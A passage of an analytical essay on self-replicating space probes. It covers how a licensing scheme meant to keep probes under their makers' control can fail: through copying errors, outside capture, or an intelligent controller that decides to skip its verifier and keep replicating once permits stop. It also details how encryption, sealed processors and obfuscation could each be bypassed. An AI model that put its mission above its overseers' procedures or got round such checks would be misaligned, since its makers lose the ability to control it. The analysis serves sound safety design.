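| 10⁻¹² | 0.28 | About 25% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0028 | About 0.3% |

Error correction can achieve probabilities this small. Suppose the blueprint contains a thousand bits where a single error would disable the verifier and leave the constructor switched on. The thousand is a guess, since nobody has designed such a probe. With the error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ that Ellery and Eiben would like, p is 10⁻¹² and the fleet has about a one-in-four chance of producing an unchecked copy. With the five-way vote, p is 10⁻¹⁴ and the chance is 0.3%. Voting among seven copies would lower it far more. These figures assume that the stored copies fail independently, but a defect in the vote-counting circuit could spoil all the copies at once.

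Wiley compares probes with cells to argue that the risk is low, but the comparison holds only if the origin gives its probes a set of safeguards comparable to a cell's. He estimates that exploring the galaxy takes about a hundred billion replications, whereas a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime. Many people never get cancer, so he concludes that even if probes were no better engineered than cells, the risk for the whole galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. But a cell usually has to lose several separate safeguards before it becomes cancerous, and a probe might have only one. A tumour also normally dies with the patient, whereas an unchecked line of probes could spread through the rest of the galaxy.

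Still, Wiley is right that good engineering can handle the number of copying events without great difficulty. If accidents were the only danger, an origin could reasonably expect no unchecked copy ever to appear.

### Decisions by the probe's controller

The calculation doesn't work for deliberate changes. It treats each copying event as an independent random event, but probes that run the same software will make the same decision in the same circumstances.

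A controller could have a reason to omit the verifier without being hostile to the origin. Ellery thinks a probe would need artificial intelligence to operate effectively, and Wiley expects the probes of an advanced civilization to be far more intelligent than people. Wiley also notes that probes can continue their mission after the society that sent them has died out. Suppose the controller's main goal is to explore as many stars as possible, and the licences stop coming. Exploration will end if it keeps waiting, so a controller that ranks the mission above the procedure will build a child without a verifier.

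Let f be the probability that the software would make this choice in some particular situation, and let c be the probability that any one probe gets into that situation. The probes meet their circumstances separately, but they share the software, so the chance of at least one unchecked copy is

f × [1 − (1 − c)ᴺ]

Say f is 1% and c is one in a billion. In a fleet of 2.8 × 10¹¹, about 280 probes will meet the situation, so the bracket is practically 1 and the overall chance is 1%. If the origin makes the situation a hundred times rarer, about three probes will still meet it, and the chance drops only to 0.94%. The fleet is so large that some probe will meet almost any circumstance, so the result depends mainly on whether the software is sound.

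One advantage of shared software is that a larger fleet is no more likely to go wrong. If f, the chance that the software is flawed, is 1%, the risk is the same for a hundred billion probes as for a few billion. If each probe had an independent 1% risk instead, an unchecked copy would be almost certain in either fleet. But when shared software is flawed, many probes may remove their verifiers at once, and nearly all of them could if the trigger is the end of radio contact with the origin.

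Redundancy cannot reduce f, because five copies of a flawed program all give the same vote, and error correction preserves the flaw in every descendant. The origin can test the program before launch, and testing one probe in effect tests them all, but only for the situations the testers think of.

Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone can fully control a machine that learns or evolves, and they regard partial control as worse than none because it gives an illusion of control. They would fix the weights of the controller's neural networks so that it cannot learn, and let the machines receive messages but not send them to one another. Fixed weights make behaviour more predictable, but they may be hard to achieve, since Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that analogue circuits need some adjustment to compensate for manufacturing variations. A controller that cannot learn is also a doubtful choice for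 a probe that has to build factories in places nobody has seen.

Wiley would answer that intelligence makes probes safer, because a brilliant probe would easily notice that one of its offspring was abnormal. He proposes that we dismiss any scenario we couldn't imagine happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans. That test works well against the idea of probes mindlessly consuming the galaxy, but it doesn't rule out an unchecked copy. Brilliant and wise humans a thousand light-years from home might well stop waiting two thousand years for each permit, especially if they believed nobody was left to grant one. A probe intelligent enough to notice a missing verifier is also intelligent enough to leave one out, so safety depends on whether the probe keeps the goals its makers gave it.

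### Capture by an outsider

An outsider who captured a probe could deliberately edit its blueprint and set the new version to work. This would require no accident or software flaw, and the error rate of the memory would make no difference.

Wiley sets aside the possibility that a malevolent civilization might release a runaway probe, because neither side in the debate about mutation had it in mind. An origin that relies on licences can't set it aside so easily, because its own fleet delivers a working factory and its plans to every star it visits. Ellery suggests that a visiting probe might have left a universal constructor on the Moon in exchange for the materials it used, buried where only a technologically advanced society would find it.

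How much this adds to the danger depends on who the outsiders are. If Tipler was right that any civilization capable of interstellar radio could build a self-replicating probe within a few centuries, an outsider that advanced doesn't need to steal one. Capture matters most for a society that can edit a probe but couldn't yet have designed one, and that stage might be brief. The galaxy may contain no outsiders, but Wiley says that common estimates of the number of civilizations ever to arise in it almost never fall below 10,000. Even small risks add up when different parties make the decisions. If there were 10,000 civilizations, and each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of capturing a probe and releasing an unchecked version, the chance that at least one would do it is 63%, though both inputs are speculative.

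### Why an unchecked line would spread

One unchecked copy matters because its descendants don't have to wait for permission to copy themselves, so over time they make up a growing share of all probes. This is natural selection in its simplest form, and it doesn't require anyone to want to spread.

Unchecked probes have the largest advantage when licensed probes must get their licences by radio. Suppose a probe needs 500 years to travel to the next star and 500 to build its offspring, so an unchecked line completes a generation every 1,000 years. A licensed line 1,000 light-years from home also waits 2,000 years for each reply, so each of its generations takes 3,000 years. At two offspring per probe per generation, one unchecked probe becomes 19,683 in 9,000 years, while one licensed probe becomes 27.

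If the probes carry licences signed in advance, the licensed and unchecked lines grow at the same speed until the licences run out. Freitas and Merkle describe a population's growth rate as its birth rate minus its death rate. Once the licences are gone, the licensed line has no births and shrinks whenever a probe fails. The unchecked line keeps growing as long as its births exceed its deaths, so eventually only unchecked probes remain.

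Selection might then favour further changes. Ellery describes cancer as an evolutionary process within the body, in which cells gain an advantage by losing the genes that repair DNA. Kowald argues that lower accuracy, up to a point, makes copying faster, so an unchecked line might similarly gain from dropping some quality checks. But selection can act only on inherited differences, and good error correction leaves very few of them. Selection also cannot produce the first unchecked copy, only multiply its descendants.

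Geography also limits the spread. Wiley points out that a line of mutants that prey on other probes begins inside the region the original probes have already reached. If both travel at the same speed, the mutants never overtake the outer edge. Most accidental copies would also appear late, because two-thirds of all copying in a 24-generation fleet happens in the last generation. But an unchecked line could still grow behind the edge, because a licensed probe that builds a few offspring and stops leaves most of a star system's material untouched. The line's growth would slow as that material ran out, but by then it would have done what the origin wanted to prevent.

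A line of unchecked probes would survive only if the probes replicated faster than they failed. Ellery cites Ashworth's *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (2022) for this condition. Ashworth examined recent claims that such machines must fail after a certain number of generations. He considered growth rates, propulsion, the size of the initial factory, and the motives of both the launching civilization and the machines, and concluded that probes may spread freely across the galaxy if initial conditions are favourable. He doubts that runaway growth is inevitable, but he also rejects the idea that something must stop it.

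A line that starts from a single probe can die out by bad luck even when that condition holds. Suppose each unchecked probe launches two children and then stops, and each child has a probability s of reaching its star and building children of its own. The probability x that the whole line eventually dies out satisfies

x = (1 − s + sx)²

because each child must either fail, with probability 1 − s, or succeed and found a line that dies out later. If s is 50% or less, extinction is certain. At 60% it is 44%, so a single unchecked copy has a slightly better than even chance of founding a permanent line, and three separate ones have a 91% chance between them. At 90%, the risk of extinction is only about 1%, and one copy is almost always enough.

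An origin couldn't safely rely on a low s, because licensed and unchecked probes have the same engines and factories. If too few unchecked children survived to sustain a line, a licensed fleet with the same number of offspring would die out too.

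## Encrypting the blueprint so that the licence is the key

Premise 4 is that some probe can obtain a blueprint for an unchecked copy. An origin can try to prevent this by storing the blueprint only in encrypted form and making the licence the decryption key. A probe without a licence would then have no blueprint it could read, even if no part of it checked permits.

The Foresight safeguards, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, include two guidelines on encryption. Under the first, any self-replicating device that stores a full description of its own manufacture should encrypt it "such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint". Under the second, developers should use encrypted instruction sets to "discourage irresponsible proliferation and piracy". The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines as a whole might be a little too cautious, but he found encryption as a defence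 against hijacking the most interesting idea in them. Living cells constantly fight viruses that take over their machinery, and Dyson wondered whether cells had evolved a way to encrypt their vital genes, and whether this might explain why animal and plant genes are split up by stretches of other DNA.

A cell that encrypted its genes would still have to read them, so it would need to contain the key, and a virus inside the cell could use that key too. Replicators have the same problem, and neither guideline specifies where to keep the key. A probe that carries its own key can read its blueprint at any time, so to control replication, the origin has to keep the key at home and release it through licences.

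### A signature that also decrypts

The origin could do this with an ordinary cipher by sending the key when it approves a copy. But only someone who has the secret key can encrypt a blueprint with it, which is awkward when a probe has to prepare a locked blueprint for its child. Identity-based encryption solves this problem by letting anyone encrypt a message to a name or number using public information. Only the holder of a master secret can produce the decryption key for that name or number.

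The cryptographer Adi Shamir asked for such a scheme in 1984, to simplify encrypted email. Alice would encrypt a message to "bob@company.com", even if Bob had never set up a key, and Bob would get his decryption key from a central authority. Boneh and Franklin (2003) proposed a practical scheme in *Identity-Based Encryption from the Weil Pairing* and observed that earlier attempts all had serious drawbacks. Some were secure only if users did not collude, and others relied on tamper-resistant hardware.

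Their scheme uses points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point P by a whole number s means adding P to itself s times. This is easy to do, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from P and sP on an ordinary computer. The scheme also needs a pairing, a function e that takes two points and returns a number, with the property that

e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)ᵃᵇ

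Here is how the origin would use it for licences:

- **Keys.** The origin picks a secret number s and a public point P, and puts P and sP in every probe.
- **Licence.** A public function H turns the serial number n into a point, Q = H(n). The licence is the point sQ, which only the origin can compute.
- **Encryption.** To lock a message K to serial number n, the sender picks a random number r and calculates the mask e(Q, sP)ʳ. The ciphertext is the point rP together with K, scrambled with the mask.
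- **Decryption.** The holder of the licence calculates e(sQ, rP), which gives the same mask, and uses it to unscramble K.

The two masks agree because the pairing lets s and r move from one place to another:

e(sQ, rP) = e(Q, P)ˢʳ = e(Q, sP)ʳ

The sender knows r but not s, while the licence holder has sQ but does not know r. An eavesdropper has P, sP, rP and Q, and would have to calculate e(Q, P)ˢʳ from them. Boneh and Franklin proved that anyone who can break the basic scheme can also do this calculation, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof assumes that the scheme's hash functions are perfectly random.

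A toy version replaces the points on a curve with the numbers 0 to 10, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The pairing of x and y is the remainder when 2 to the power xy is divided by 23. Let P be 3 and s be 7. Then sP is 21, which leaves a remainder of 10. Suppose H turns serial number 4471 into 5, so Q is 5. The licence sQ is then 35, which leaves 2.

To lock a message to this serial number, the sender picks r = 4. The point rP is 12, which leaves 1. The pairing of Q and sP is 2⁵⁰, which leaves 18, and 18⁴ leaves 4, so the mask is 4, or 0100 in binary. The licence holder pairs the licence, 2, with rP, 1, and gets 2², which is also 4. If the message is 1001, the sender flips each bit where the mask has a 1, which gives 1101. Applying the same mask again restores 1001. Anyone can break this toy by trying the ten possible values of s until one turns 3 into 10, but a real curve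 has far too many values to try.

The licence sQ is also a digital signature on the serial number. *Short signatures from the Weil pairing*, by Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, introduced this kind of signature, now called BLS after their initials. A probe can check it by confirming that e(sQ, P) equals e(Q, sP), both of which are 18 in the toy version. One use the paper proposes for short signatures is product registration, in which a customer types in a signature printed on a CD label. A pirate can delete the check if the software merely checks the signature, but if the signature is the key that decrypts the software, deleting the decryption step leaves the pirate with gibberish.

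### A licensed build

A blueprint is too long to encrypt conveniently with points on a curve, so the origin encrypts it with an ordinary cipher under a random key K and then locks only K to a serial number. A licensed build would go like this:

1. Before launch, the origin stores two things in probe 12: the blueprint encrypted with K, and K locked to serial number 4471. It leaves no readable copy of either on board.
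2. The probe arrives, gathers materials and asks for the licence. The origin replies with sQ for number 4471.
3. The probe uses the licence to recover K, and K to decrypt the blueprint.
4. The constructor builds a child from the decrypted blueprint. The copier duplicates the encrypted one.
5. The parent uses the public key to lock K to the child's serial number, 9035, and gives the child the encrypted blueprint and the locked K. It then erases K and the decrypted blueprint, and launches the child.

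Step 4 suits von Neumann's design well. His copier never interprets the blueprint, so it works just as well on ciphertext. Only the constructor has to read the blueprint, and it can't do so without a licence.

When a separate verifier checks the licence, an unlicensed probe still carries a complete set of usable instructions, so removing the verifier lets the constructor build from them. Encrypting the blueprint so that the licence is the key leaves no separate check to remove, because a controller that skips the decryption has only random-looking bits to give the constructor.

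A probe that has never received a licence therefore cannot build copies from its stored blueprint, even if it stops hearing from the origin and decides to continue exploring anyway. An outsider who captures it just after launch gets only the ciphertext. An accident is also very unlikely to reveal the key. If K has 128 bits and each of the 2.8 × 10¹¹ copying events in a 24-generation fleet produced one random guess at it, the chance of any correct guess would be less than 10⁻²⁷. In a fleet that triples every generation, two-thirds of the probes are new at the end of each generation and have not yet used a licence, so this protection would cover most of the fleet, provided the new probes' parents followed step 5.

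However, the encryption can't cover anything the probe needs to read before the licence arrives. A probe that has to repair itself during a voyage of thousands of years needs readable plans for its spare parts. If the licence covers only finished spacecraft, the plans for the machinery that Freitas's seed duplicates first must also be readable. Together, these plans might describe enough of the probe for a capable controller to design the rest.

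The origin must also keep the licence secret on its way to the probe. An ordinary signed permit can travel openly because it names its holder, and a probe with a different number and a working verifier will reject it. But if the licence is also a key, anyone who intercepts it and has captured the matching ciphertext can decrypt it. To prevent this, the origin could add a second layer of encryption that only probe 12 can remove.

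### Publishing keys on a timetable

With a separate verifier, the origin could give each probe a stock of licences before launch to avoid the long wait for a radio reply. When the licence is the decryption key, doing this defeats the purpose, because the probe could decrypt its blueprint at any time.

A service already running on Earth suggests a way to shorten the wait. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) uses Boneh and Franklin's scheme for timelock encryption, which keeps a message unreadable until a chosen time. It relies on the League of Entropy, a network of 23 computers run by companies, universities and foundations. Every 30 seconds, at least 13 of them jointly produce a BLS signature on the number of the current round, and the network publishes the signature. To lock a message until next Tuesday, the sender encrypts it to the number of a round due that day. When the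 network publishes that round's signature, anyone can use it to decrypt the message. The network does no extra work and has no record that the message exists.

An origin could similarly broadcast one signature a year and lock each blueprint to the year in which it wants a copy built. A probe a thousand light-years away would receive each signature a thousand years late, but it wouldn't have to wait for a round trip because it wouldn't need to ask for one. The origin could halt the programme by ceasing to broadcast, although signatures already sent would keep reaching that probe for another thousand years. However, each signature would open every blueprint locked to that year. Gailly and colleagues also describe locking a message to a set of conditions, such as a date and a sum of money. The network signs the description of those conditions once they hold. An origin could use this to approve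 copying only in a particular region, or only after a good report from the first probes.

A civilization that has to protect one secret for millions of years, through changes of government and perhaps wars, would also have good reason to divide it among many sites. The League of Entropy divides s among its computers in this way. No computer has ever held the whole of s, and any 13 shares are enough to produce a signature. Boneh and Franklin had suggested the same arrangement for their scheme and shown that a pairing can expose any member who supplies a false share.

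A large quantum computer would break both BLS signatures and the encryption built on them, as Gailly and colleagues acknowledge. *Trapdoors for Hard Lattices and New Cryptographic Constructions* (Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan, 2007) describes a likely replacement, because no efficient quantum attack on it is known. It uses a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, in hundreds of dimensions. The public key is a large table of numbers, A, that defines the lattice, and the secret key is a set of unusually short steps between its points. To license serial number n, the origin uses the short steps to find a list of small whole numbers, x, such that A times x equals H(n), with the arithmetic wrapping round at a fixed limit. Anyone can check x, but finding a small enough x without the secret key appears infeasible. This x is both a signature on n and the key that decrypts messages locked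 to n.

Any identity-based encryption scheme allows this double use, because it can be turned into a signature scheme, an observation that Boneh and Franklin credit to the cryptographer Moni Naor. The decryption key for a name serves as the signature on that name, and anyone can verify it by encrypting a random message to the name and checking whether the key decrypts it. An origin could therefore switch to another identity-based scheme, built on different mathematics, and still have licences that are also keys.

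### Making a copying error ruin the blueprint

The first Foresight guideline is meant instead to stop mutations from spreading. If any copying error turns the whole blueprint into noise, a probe with a damaged blueprint cannot reproduce. Whether encryption has this effect depends on how the designer applies the cipher.

A standard cipher such as AES encrypts blocks of 128 bits, and a longer message needs a rule, called a mode, for handling many blocks. Dworkin (2001), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation Methods and Techniques*, defined five modes for the American standards agency, NIST. In one of them, counter mode, the cipher encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to produce a long mask, and the sender flips each bit of the message where the mask has a 1. If the message is 1011 and the mask is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101. If a copying error then flips the second bit,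 the ciphertext becomes 1001 and decrypts to 1111. Only the second bit of the message has changed, the same result as if the error had occurred in an unencrypted copy.

A presentation from NIST (2023) compares the effects of one flipped bit of ciphertext in several modes:

| Method | What the error changes in the decrypted blueprint |
|---|---|
| Counter mode or output feedback | One bit |
| Electronic codebook | One block of 128 bits |
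| Cipher block chaining | One block of 128 bits and one further bit |
| Key wrapping or format-preserving encryption | Everything |

Only the last row meets the guideline. In a trillion-bit blueprint, one garbled block might spoil a single component and leave the rest of the probe intact. If that component was a safeguard, the error would produce the kind of mutant the guideline was meant to prevent.

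In some of these modes, an attacker can also change the blueprint deliberately. NIST warns that counter mode, output feedback and cipher block chaining are malleable, meaning someone can alter the ciphertext to cause a predictable change in the message. It cites researchers who altered program files encrypted with cipher block chaining so that the decrypted files could run code an attacker chose. In counter mode, an outsider who could not read the blueprint but knew where it described a safeguard could disable that safeguard by flipping the right bits. The probe would then receive a genuine licence and build the altered design.

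To meet the guideline, the origin needs a wide-block cipher, which treats the entire blueprint as one block so that every bit of the output depends on every bit of the input. It could also use Ronald Rivest's all-or-nothing transform. For the transform, the origin scrambles the blueprint with a random temporary key before the main encryption. It then combines that key with a digest of the scrambled text and stores the result at the end. The reader has to recompute the digest to recover the key. If any bit is wrong, the digest and the key will be wrong too, and the whole blueprint will come out as noise.

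A simple checksum would also detect the error, but the probe would have to compare the checksum and refuse to build if it was wrong. A faulty or altered probe might skip that step. Randomizing the blueprint doesn't depend on that step, because no probe can build from noise. A licence used as a key has the same advantage over a licence that a verifier checks.

Encrypting the blueprint would make otherwise harmless errors fatal. Space engineers routinely achieve an error rate of one wrong bit in a billion. At that rate, a trillion-bit blueprint would have about a thousand errors, and every probe would be unable to reproduce. At one in 10¹⁵, about one copy in a thousand would fail. The origin would therefore have to apply an error-correcting code to the encrypted blueprint, so that the probe repairs the ciphertext before decrypting it. Encryption would then ruin only the few copies that the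 code could not repair.

Errors can still occur in the decrypted blueprint while the constructor is using it. Like manufacturing defects, they affect only the child's body, provided the parent gives the child a copy of the ciphertext, as in step 4.

### What the first licence gives away

In step 3, probe 12 decrypts the blueprint so that it can build one child. It then has the key K, a readable blueprint and a working constructor, so it can build a second child without a second licence. The licence therefore cannot enforce the permitted number of copies. In step 5, the probe is supposed to erase what it has read, but the origin cannot confirm that it did.

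The probe could also give its child the decrypted blueprint. Neither the child nor its descendants would ever need a licence, since each parent would pass on the readable version. For the origin's purposes, the child would be an unchecked copy. Encryption therefore only postpones premise 4 until the first licence arrives. In a fleet of hundreds of billions of probes, each has to read the blueprint to reproduce, and unchecked copying can begin if just one of them keeps it.

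The disclosure would also spread beyond one family of probes. In the scheme as described, every probe has the same ciphertext and the same K, with K locked to each probe's own serial number. K might be only 256 bits long, so a single short radio message could unlock every probe in range, including those that had never received a licence.

The obvious fix is to encrypt the blueprint separately for each copy, with a new K each time. Boneh and Franklin's definition of security suits this because it covers attackers who already have some keys. The attacker can ask for the decryption keys to as many names as it likes. It then picks a name whose key it has not received and submits two messages of equal length. It receives one of them, chosen at random and encrypted to that name, and has to guess which it is. The scheme is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than chance. Having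 many old licences therefore does not help an attacker decrypt a ciphertext that requires a new one.

But the guarantee covers only messages the attacker has not already seen. Every ciphertext in the fleet contains the same blueprint, so a probe that has opened one has no reason to open another. As with unforgeability, the theorem remains true, but the probe does not need to defeat the encryption. Separate encryption does prevent a leaked short K from unlocking the fleet, but a renegade could transmit the blueprint itself. Sending a trillion bits at a thousand bits a second would take about 32 years, which is short for a fleet that takes centuries to build each generation.

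Separate encryption also takes a lot of storage if the origin does it all before launch. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, and 2.8 × 10¹¹ ciphertexts of that size would fill about 35 billion terabytes. A parent could instead make a new ciphertext for each child, which identity-based encryption makes convenient, but then the origin has to trust the parent to do it.

A more ambitious repair would give each generation a different design. The first probe would carry an encrypted blueprint for a second design, probes of the second design would carry one for a third, and so on. Opening one blueprint would then reveal nothing about the next. The origin would have to invent and test a design for each generation it wanted, 24 in the case of Ellery's fleet, and the designs would have to differ enough that a probe couldn't work out the next one from the one before.

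Even so, a probe that has decrypted the blueprint for the second design can keep building that design. It could give each child the readable blueprint instead of the encrypted third one, and those children could do the same, so the probes could multiply without new designs. The repair would work only if probes of the second design couldn't build their own kind. That protection would come from limiting what the probes can make and would no longer depend on keeping the blueprint secret.

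Revocation doesn't solve this problem. For email, Boneh and Franklin suggest adding the date to an employee's address, so that he needs a new key every day. When he leaves, the company stops issuing keys and he can't read any later messages. This works because later messages contain new information. But he can keep everything he read while he worked there, and a probe needs only one old blueprint to keep building copies.

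An origin could still use revocation to control improvements. Tipler expected probes to receive new programs, and the origin could encrypt these and give keys only to probes that had followed the rules. A line that had broken away would then have to keep using the design it had already decrypted or invent a better one. That might slow the line's spread, but it would not stop the probes from reproducing.

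Even a probe that never receives a licence has the ciphertext for as long as the probe lasts. If the origin learns that someone can forge its signatures, it can tell working verifiers to switch to a new public key, but it cannot change the key on ciphertext that an outsider has already copied. The outsider can store that copy until somebody breaks the cipher, leaks the right licence or steals the master secret s, which opens everything locked under the matching public key.

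Cryptographers have misjudged much shorter periods. Gailly and colleagues report that Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that he expected to take 35 years to solve. Two independent efforts solved it in 2019, fifteen years early. One ran the calculation on an ordinary processor for three and a half years, and the other took two months with specialized hardware. Rivest meant the calculation to be finished eventually, so neither effort had to break a cipher. But he only had to predict the speed of computers over a few decades, whereas an origin that hands out encrypted blueprints has to predict every advance in computing and mathematics for as long as any copy of them survives.

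## Keeping the decrypted blueprint from the machine that uses it

A licensed probe can go on copying itself because decryption leaves it with a blueprint that it can read and keep. The origin might prevent this by confining the decrypted blueprint to a sealed module, which is hardware that uses a secret without revealing it to whoever has the hardware. The module would receive the licence, decrypt the blueprint internally and send the constructor one command at a time, so the probe's controller could supervise the work without seeing the blueprint. Once the child was finished, the module would erase the decrypted blueprint.

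Software companies similarly want customers to run programs but not copy them, and cryptographers have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Their methods keep a program secret or limit how often it runs. An origin must also consider whether a probe could get the design another way.

### Other ways to learn the design

The easiest way around blueprint encryption is to record the commands sent to the tools. Each tool needs an instruction it can carry out, such as drilling a 4 mm hole 30 mm from the edge of a plate. The controller, or an outsider who taps the wiring, could store these instructions and send them to the tools again later. The module could encrypt the instructions all the way to the drill, but a camera can still record the drill's movements.

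Such a recording is the kind of blueprint von Neumann preferred. Taylor explains in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that von Neumann thought a replicator should store the steps of its construction in order, like a recipe, rather than a picture of how its parts fit together. A probe would build an unchecked copy by playing back the recording without the steps that make the verifier and the sealed module. Its copier could duplicate the recording for the child.

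Playing back recorded commands could fail if the module adjusts its commands during the work, for example to handle different impurities in the next asteroid's ore or to slow the feed for a worn cutter. But the controller can also record the sensor readings that prompt these adjustments, and each licensed copy provides another example to learn from.

A probe can also measure a finished machine. Von Neumann considered this method, called self-inspection, but preferred a stored description, which doesn't change, partly because a working machine keeps changing during the inspection, as Taylor explains. In 1976 and 1977, Richard Laing showed that self-inspection could work, at least for abstract machines. His *Automation self-reference* (1977) described a machine that starts with no description of itself and still reproduces. This refuted a conjecture of von Neumann's and confirmed one of Michael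 Arbib's, who first proposed self-replicating probes.

In the version that Freitas and Merkle give, the original machine has a small builder that can make only a fixed set of tools, a general constructor that follows descriptions, a destroyer and, optionally, some cargo. It reproduces like this:

1. The small builder makes four temporary tools: an analyser, an inferrer, a second general constructor and a second destroyer.
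2. The analyser moves over the original machine and identifies its parts. The inferrer uses the results to direct the second constructor, which builds an emitter.
3. The emitter produces a description of the whole original machine.
4. The second destroyer removes the emitter.
5. The original destroyer removes the four temporary tools.
6. The original constructor follows the description and builds a copy of every part of the machine, including the cargo.
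7. The original destroyer removes the description.

There are now two machines, and the decrypted blueprint exists only from step 3 through step 7. Encrypting the blueprint lets the origin protect one record of the design, but the body of every probe also records the design.

Freitas and Merkle also report the objection that self-inspection gets harder as machines become more complex. One critic, Friedman, allowed that it might be practical if a machine could identify its parts by reading serial numbers. But he couldn't conceive how sensors would reach the inside of a machine made of trillions of trillions of molecular parts, where most of its structure lies. That difficulty is serious for molecular machines but less serious for a factory made of motors, furnaces and drills. A probe also doesn't have to examine itself while it is running. It could build one licensed child, switch it off and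 take it apart, which would deal with von Neumann's worry about machines that change during the examination.

Measuring a part does not reveal everything needed to copy it. The shape and composition of a turbine blade may not show how fast the metal cooled, and a blade that cooled at the wrong speed might crack. A recording of the commands would supply that information, so a probe with both the measurements and the recording has much less to work out.

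Engineers have tried the idea on a very small scale. Suthakorn and Chirikjian built a transistor circuit from LEGO parts with no stored instructions for its own construction. Information about the circuit's layout went into the circuit itself, which then directed a robot to assemble a replica. The circuit did not reproduce the robot, which its inventors compared to deer reproducing without the forest reproducing too. A probe would also have to copy the robot that does the assembly.

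Self-inspection would also make manufacturing defects heritable. A probe that copied its own body would pass on a disabled verifier, even if its stored blueprint was sound. Freitas and Merkle report Peter Silcox's more general warning that if a random variation disabled whatever prevented self-inspecting replicators from evolving, all their descendants could lose that restraint.

To repair itself, a probe also needs readable plans for its spare parts and information about what a healthy part does, so that it can identify which one has failed. The origin could move this information into the sealed module too, but the module would then have to work throughout a journey of thousands of years. If it failed, the probe would lose the information needed to repair it.

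Finally, an able designer might invent another self-replicating machine without seeing the original plans. People have done this many times with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. Edgar Codd's self-replicating machine needed about 100 million cells, and a later researcher reduced that to 94,794. Langton's loop needed 86. According to Freitas and Merkle, by 1993 there was a five-cell pattern that copied itself in 17 steps. Some researchers also saw small replicators appear on their own in a random "soup" of cells.

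These results show that replication does not depend on any single design. They are weak evidence about real machines, because the grid supplies a cellular automaton's raw material, whereas a probe has to mine and refine its own. But a probe trying to develop a new design would start with a working factory and a complete example of a replicator, and it might have centuries to experiment. A probe with the kind of controller Ellery and Eiben recommend, which cannot learn, might never succeed, but the brilliant probes that Wiley expects probably would.

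### Sealed processors

*Towards a Theory of Software Protection* (Goldreich, 1987) gave the first thorough theory of how to run a program without revealing it. Goldreich argued that some physical protection is necessary, because anyone can copy software that has none. Selling a separate sealed computer for every program would be too expensive, so the compromise, which others had suggested, was to seal only the processor. The processor contains a decryption key, and the program stays encrypted in ordinary memory. The processor fetches an instruction, decrypts it, carries it out and encrypts any result before storing it.

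Encryption alone is not enough, because an observer can still see which memory locations the processor visits. If it returns to the same 400 locations ten thousand times while building a probe, the observer can guess that the probe has ten thousand identical parts. Goldreich described the problem as a game. A magician has a set of numbered balls in closed boxes, and someone secretly tells him which ball to fetch. An audience sees which boxes he reaches into but not whether he takes a ball, leaves one or does nothing. If he reaches into every box each time, the audience learns nothing about which ball he was told to fetch, but a processor that did this would have to scan all its memory for each instruction.

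Goldreich found a much faster method, in which the magician reaches into far fewer boxes and keeps moving the balls around. Ostrovsky, in *An Efficient Software Protection Scheme*, reduced the slowdown further, to a power of the logarithm of the program's running time, which Goldreich had conjectured was impossible. The logarithm grows slowly, and for a program of a million steps it is about 20. Ostrovsky's scheme also needs physical protection for only one chip with a fixed number of registers, the small stores that a processor works from. The two combined their results in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*. Cryptographers still call a machine oblivious if its pattern of memory visits reveals nothing.

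Software protection is secure if someone who has the encrypted program and the sealed processor, and can experiment with them freely, can't feasibly work out anything they couldn't work out from a black box. The black box accepts any input and returns only the program's output and the time and storage the program used.

The controller receives the sealed module's output. This is harmless for a company that sells a chess program, because the output is a series of moves, and nobody can run those moves as a chess program. In a probe, the output is the complete series of commands for building a probe. Even if the processor leaked nothing else, the controller would still have a recipe after the first licensed copy.

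This also assumes that the seal holds. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum thought that a fully shielded processor was still too expensive. They also worried that, because it uses its secret key at every step, a single leak of the key would break the whole scheme. Commercial processors with sealed areas have since become common, and researchers with physical access have repeatedly extracted secrets from them. An outsider who captured a probe could work on extracting its secrets for as long as it liked, with nobody nearby to notice.

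### Obfuscated programs

An origin that doesn't trust seals might try to protect the blueprint with mathematics alone. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. The probe would run the obfuscated program on an ordinary, unsealed computer. The signature check could be mixed so thoroughly into the program that a probe couldn't find it and remove it.

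Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a virtual black box, so that having its code would be no more useful than being able to run it on chosen inputs and see the outputs. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first published in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

Suppose one program returns 562 when it receives the password 318 and returns 0 for anything else. A second program runs any program it is given on 318 and reveals a secret if the answer is 562. If the numbers are long enough, someone who can only run the programs and see their outputs will never guess the password or learn the secret. But someone who has the first program's code, however scrambled, can give it to the second program and get the secret. Barak and colleagues combined such pieces into a single program whose source code anyone can recover from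 any working version of it.

They acknowledged that their counterexample was contrived and that weaker kinds of obfuscation might still be useful. The theorem leaves open whether a program that contains a blueprint can be obfuscated, because such a program isn't designed to reveal its secrets in this way. *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that cryptographers have built virtual black boxes for some very specific kinds of program.

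For programs in general, most research now concerns a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody should be able to tell which one an obfuscated version came from. For example, if one program calculates (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1, the obfuscated version would not show which formula it came from. Gupte and colleagues admit that it is hard at first to see what this protects, but Goldwasser and Rothblum proved in 2007 that it is the best possible obfuscation, meaning that an obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar length that does the same job.

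A best-possible obfuscator gives a blueprint only modest protection. A program could do the same job as the original by checking the licence and then printing a stored list of commands. If that program is no longer than the original, the obfuscator ensures that the probe learns no more than it could from the list. This would hide the reasoning behind the design, such as why a strut is twice as thick as it seems to need to be, but a probe can build from the list without that reasoning.

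Obfuscation also can't stop the owner from reusing a licence. The owner can save a copy of the obfuscated program before running it and restore that copy afterwards, and the restored program has no record of the serial numbers accepted during the run.

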